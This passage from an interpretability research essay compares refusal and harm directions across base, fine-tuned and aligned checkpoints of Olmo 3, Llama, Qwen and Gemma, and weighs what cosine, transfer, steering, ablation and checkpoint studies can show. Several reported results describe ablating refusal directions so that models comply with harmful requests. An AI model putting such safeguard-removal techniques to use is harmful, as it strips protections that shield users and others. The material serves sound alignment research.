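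For patching, it also helps to report how many pairs of requests show an effect with the same sign as the average. When Reblitz-Richardson added harmful content to Llama 3.1 at layer 16, refusal moved in the expected direction in 81% of cases, compared with 51%, about chance, when he removed it.

If adding a steering vector raises refusals, subtracting it should lower them, provided the model's refusal rate without steering leaves room for both changes. Random vectors of the same length should do neither. The effect should also keep the same sign at several steering strengths and at layers before those that determine the reply.

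In a forced-coupling experiment, the copy trained on shuffled verdicts should not show the same flip.

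## What comparing base and aligned checkpoints can show

Two studies compared Olmo 3 7B before and after alignment and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that post-training created the refusal direction, because its cosine similarity with the base model's harmful-minus-harmless direction is only 0.155. Maruyama and Pace also computed harmful-minus-harmless directions in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, but wrote that the final directions "seem not to be created from scratch during alignment".

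Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Maruyama and Pace also found that the direction changed more between the base model and supervised fine-tuning than at any other step they measured. They reached a different conclusion because they tested whether a direction from one checkpoint still worked in another, which cosine similarity does not measure.

### Similarity, transfer and causal use

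Researchers compare checkpoints with three kinds of test. A similarity test measures the cosine between the directions computed in each model. A transfer test uses a direction from one model in the other, either to classify prompts or to steer replies. A test of causal use applies ablation or interchange patching within one model to check whether that model's refusals depend on its own direction.

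A refusal direction from the base model can transfer to the aligned model even when it hardly resembles the aligned model's own. Suppose the two directions both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.155. Adding the aligned direction moves the aligned model's activation 1 unit towards refusal, while adding the base direction moves it only 0.155 units. Adding the base direction at about 6.5 times the strength (1 / 0.155) moves it the same distance as the aligned direction. An experimenter who tried several strengths could therefore make the aligned model refuse using the base direction.

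At that strength, steering with the base direction also moves the activation about 6.4 units perpendicular to the aligned direction. This perpendicular movement could garble the reply or cause a refusal through a different mechanism. To test this, the experimenter could split the base direction into components parallel and perpendicular to the aligned direction, and steer with each separately.

Unlike steering, ablation has no adjustable strength. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations in the aligned model are 10 units apart along its refusal direction. With a cosine of 0.155 between the base and aligned directions, only 1.55 units of that gap lie along the base direction. Removing them shortens the gap along the aligned direction by 0.155 × 1.55, or 0.24 units, so nearly 98% of it remains. We should therefore expect ablating the base direction to fail in the aligned model,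 even if steering with it at high strength works.

Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so a low value cannot explain why a chat model's refusal direction often induces refusal in the base model when the base model's direction fails to do so in the chat model. The difference may arise because the two vectors have different lengths, or because one model needs a smaller change in its activations before it refuses.

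### Refusal directions in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Du and colleagues ran similarity and transfer tests. They added each direction at its original length on harmless prompts and ablated it at every layer on harmful ones. The table gives refusal rates before and after each intervention.

| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful prompts, direction ablated | Harmless prompts, direction added |
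|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | Base | 21% → 17% | 1% → 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | SFT | 99% → 79% | 1% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | Base | 99% → 99% | 1% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruct | 98% → 1% | 0% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SFT | 98% → 36% | 0% → 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Base | 98% → 95% | 0% → 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Chat | 85% → 4% | 3% → 68% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Base | 85% → 13% | 3% → 27% |
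| Gemma 2 9B chat | Chat | 98% → 0% | 2% → 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | Base | 98% → 87% | 2% → 9% |

The base direction failed in Llama's instruct model, as the arithmetic predicts for a low cosine. But Du and colleagues did not try greater strengths, so the 8% result does not rule out that the base direction can make this model refuse.

They found it odd that the same direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts. They suggested that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model prone to refuse and that preference optimisation then reduces this tendency. However, their SFT model is a Tulu 3 checkpoint from the Allen Institute for AI, and Meta did not train its instruct model from that checkpoint. The difference could equally come from the two developers' data.

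The refusal direction from the institute's SFT model worked well in Meta's instruct model, where ablating it cut refusals from 98% to 36%. So two developers who started from the same base model ended up with refusal directions that are at least partly interchangeable. Perhaps the base model made one direction easier to learn than others. Both developers may also have trained on similarly worded refusals, which would push activations the same way if Labunets is right.

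Du and colleagues conclude that directions from base models transfer poorly to their chat versions, but not all their Qwen results fit this. Ablating the base model's direction cut the Qwen chat model's refusal rate from 85% to 13%, almost as much as ablating the chat model's own direction. An unrelated direction would be unlikely to have this effect. The result fits the view that post-training strengthened a mechanism Qwen already had, though that mechanism could have come from the instruction data that Qwen's developers apparently mixed into pretraining. Gemma's results are more like Llama's.

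### More than one refusal direction

So far, the comparison has assumed that an aligned model has a single refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 refusal directions in each of three chat models. Some came from harmful requests, others from requests that a model should decline because they are incomplete, need abilities it lacks or treat it as a person, and one from harmless prompts that models refuse by mistake.

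In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of these directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect. As the steering got stronger, each model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in much the same proportions. The direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it appealed to policy or asked for missing information.

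The directions did have different effects when ablated. Removing the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in one benchmark's non-safety sets. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal together suppressed refusals much more broadly.

Two refusal directions in the same model may have a cosine of only 0.5, so a cosine well below 1 between base and aligned checkpoints does not by itself mean that training replaced the mechanism. The cosine of 0.155 in Olmo 3 is lower than for most of these same-model pairs, but it concerns only one aligned direction. It corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, while a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees. If the aligned model had another refusal direction 60 degrees from the first, that one could be as little as 21 degrees from the base direction, a cosine of 0.93.

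Some base models decline requests in a way that sounds more like incompetence than disapproval. Their refusal directions might therefore be closer to an aligned model's direction for requests it cannot carry out than to its direction for harmful ones. This possibility is worth testing, but Joad and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so they have not made the comparison.

Their steering result also weakens the transfer test. If quite different directions produce the same refusals, a chat model's direction can work in the base model without being the one the base model uses. Each of the 11 directions came from only 32 prompts of each kind, so sampling noise could have lowered the cosines between them. But the researchers checked independent samples where they had enough prompts, and noise would not explain why safety refusals remained more like one another than like the rest.

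### Templates, tokens and layers

A cosine between two checkpoints is hard to interpret if the experimenter read the activations at different layers or tokens. Du and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best in each model. The best layer was 11 in all three Llama models, but the best token was the fourth from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the instruct model.

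The Llama base prompt ended with a new line, the word "Assistant" and a colon, so the fourth token from the end was probably the last token of the request. Zhao and colleagues found that chat models track harm at that position and refusal at the end of the template. The cosine similarity in Llama may therefore be low partly because a harm direction was compared with a refusal direction. The transfer results for Qwen and Gemma do not have this problem, because the researchers used the same layer and the last token for both models in each family.

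Reblitz-Richardson compared the base and instruct versions of Olmo 3 at the same layer and template token, but that token may function differently in each model. He measured the effective dimensionality of the activations at that position in the instruct model only, so we do not know whether the base model has a similar bottleneck.

The format check for reversed signs also applies to cosines. If the aligned model's directions under its chat template have a low cosine with its directions under plain labels, much of the difference from the base model could come from the prompt. A similar check for layers would compare every base layer with every aligned layer. Some of these many pairs will have high cosines by chance, so the experimenter should run the same search on random directions and compare the highest values.

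An extra checkpoint, fine-tuned to follow instructions but not deliberately taught values, would help even more. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), a study of preference optimisation, created neutral models of this kind. It sampled 50,000 examples from the Tulu 3 fine-tuning data, removed every example that a language model judged relevant to any of 66 values, and trained base models on 19,748 of those that remained. The study was not about the origin of refusal, but the same method would suit that question. The change from the base model to the neutral model would show the effect of learning to answer as an assistant. Safety training could then start from the neutral model, with the template unchanged.

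### Rotated representations

Fine-tuning might also rotate the whole activation space. The aligned model would then represent the same distinction along a different direction, and the cosine between the base and aligned directions would be low even if the mechanism had not changed.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) shows that a rotation can sometimes match up the activations of very different models. The researchers fitted a map that rotates activations without stretching them, and used it to transfer a refusal direction from one architecture to another. Removing the transferred direction made harmful requests succeed more often in every non-transformer model they tested. Removing a random direction transferred by the same map had a much smaller effect.

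One way to try this on Olmo 3 is to fit a rotation from the base model's activations to the instruct model's on ordinary text, apply it to the base direction, and measure its cosine with the instruct direction again. The text should contain no harmful requests or refusals, because fitting on them could align the two directions. A large rise from 0.155 would mean that much of what seemed new in the instruct direction was a change of coordinates.

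Moral and truthfulness directions changed much less than refusal directions, but this does not rule out a rotation. In thousands of dimensions, a rotation can turn some directions by 80 degrees and leave others almost unchanged. But if it mainly turned the refusal direction, there would be little difference between saying that training rotated that direction and saying that training built a new one.

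### Harm directions in 39 checkpoints

Maruyama and Pace measured the angles between directions within a model, which a rotation leaves unchanged. They used 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the finished instruct model. At layer 15 of each checkpoint, they computed one direction for general harm and one for each of seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations. They computed each of the seven from 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 ordinary instructions.

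All seven directions turned sharply between the base model and SFT, then changed little. The angles between them mostly settled early in pretraining and were still similar in the instruct model. A rotation of the whole space would explain most of this pattern, but it would preserve those angles, and the directions for privacy and hate speech moved closer to general harm during SFT. Each direction is a difference from an average over ordinary instructions, so a change in how the model represents those instructions could also have moved all seven at once. Maruyama and Pace do not settle whether it did.

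The large change at SFT is also hard to attribute to a single stage. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that the developers started the instruct model's SFT from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version. Comparing the base model with the instruct SFT checkpoint therefore covers two rounds of fine-tuning.

For the transfer test, Maruyama and Pace first used each direction to classify prompts at other checkpoints. Directions from about step 80,000 of pretraining onwards still separated harmful from harmless prompts after alignment, and post-training directions also separated them at pretraining checkpoints from about the same step. This transfer began long before midtraining, so the instruction data added there cannot explain it. A comparison of only the base and aligned models could not have shown when it began.

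However, the classification test was too easy. Even the untrained model's direction separated the two sets of prompts very well, probably because they used different words. When the researchers tested directions on harmful and harmless prompts with matched structure, accuracy was near chance for the untrained model and rose during training. The transfer test did not use these matched prompts, so shared vocabulary may account for some of its success.

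Vocabulary is a less likely explanation for the steering results. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the instruct model, which normally refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. The earliest directions made its replies incoherent. Pretraining directions from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate modestly and in the expected way, while post-training directions had a much larger effect.

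We would expect a modest effect from a direction that overlaps only a little with the aligned one. The steering coefficients went no higher than 2, far below the 6.5 in the worked example, although the cosine at layer 15 may not be exactly 0.155. The study also reports no comparison with random vectors. Son and colleagues used random unit vectors when they steered their chat models, to check that the extra refusals depended on the direction and not just on disturbing the model.

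These results make it unlikely that alignment created Olmo 3's harm direction from nothing. Maruyama and Pace steered only the instruct model, however, so the results do not establish that the base model used that direction to refuse.

### Safety values rise, then fall

Intermediate checkpoints can also reveal changes that cancel out by the end of training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed Olmo 3 7B from the base model through both SFT stages, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each checkpoint 43,960 questions, each of which set two of 265 values against each other. A language model judged which value each reply favoured, and a statistical model ranked the values from these results, much as chess ratings rank players by their games.

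Safety-related values, such as sensitivity to trauma, rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed them little. Someone who compared only the base and final models would see the net change and could easily underestimate the effect of SFT. Ai2, the institute that developed Olmo, also reports that the model handled harmful requests worse after preference training.

The ranking partly measures refusal, because for some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the highest-scoring reply was usually a refusal. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, apparently a shorter account of the same project, Sun, Conmy and Engels attribute most of the change during DPO to a lower tendency to refuse. The fall is therefore good evidence that refusal changed, but weak evidence that the model's moral judgement did. When the researchers built a second test without refusals, the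 value changes were still related to refusal, but less closely.

Even a full set of checkpoints cannot show whether safety fell during DPO because of the method, the data or what the model had already learned. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a smaller version of the DPO set, values associated with refusal rose, so DPO does not always make a model refuse less. In *Value Drifts* (2025), DPO similarly amplified whichever stance the preferred replies took.

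The training method matters too. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on the preferred replies lowered performance on every evaluation task, while DPO contrasting those replies with weaker ones improved maths and coding. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training paths, including DPO before reinforcement learning and the reverse, to separate a stage's effect from the effects of earlier stages. For the same reason, it usually keeps the data balanced until the last stage.

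Researchers can also remove training data and retrain the model. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran a low-compute version of Olmo 3's SFT from the midtraining checkpoint and tried to remove several behaviours by filtering out the examples that seemed to cause them. Refusal was the only behaviour they found that filtering could remove. This suggests that refusal in this model depends heavily on particular SFT examples. Cosine similarity could not have established that dependence. The result does not show whether those examples built a refusal mechanism or activated one that the midtraining checkpoint already had.

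| Comparison | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the base and aligned directions | How far one measured direction changed, if the prompts, layer and token match | Whether either model uses the direction, or whether another refusal direction stayed the same |
| One model's direction used to classify prompts in the other | That the direction still separates the two sets of prompts | That it represents harm, unless the sets match in wording and structure |
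| Aligned direction added to the base model | That the base model can turn this vector into a refusal | That the base model normally refuses this way |
| Base direction added to the aligned model at several strengths, with random controls | That the aligned model can still respond to the base direction | That the two directions are the same, or that the aligned model relies on the base one |
| Base direction ablated in the aligned model | Whether the aligned model's refusals depend on that direction | Much about a model's origins if ablation fails, because it may have several refusal directions |
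| Matched patching within each model | Whether harm or moral content affects refusal before and after training, and by how much | Which training stage or data caused the difference |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When a direction or behaviour changed, including changes that later reversed | Whether the method, the data or earlier training caused the change |
| New training runs that vary one stage or dataset | What that stage or dataset causes under that recipe | Whether the developer's full training works the same way |
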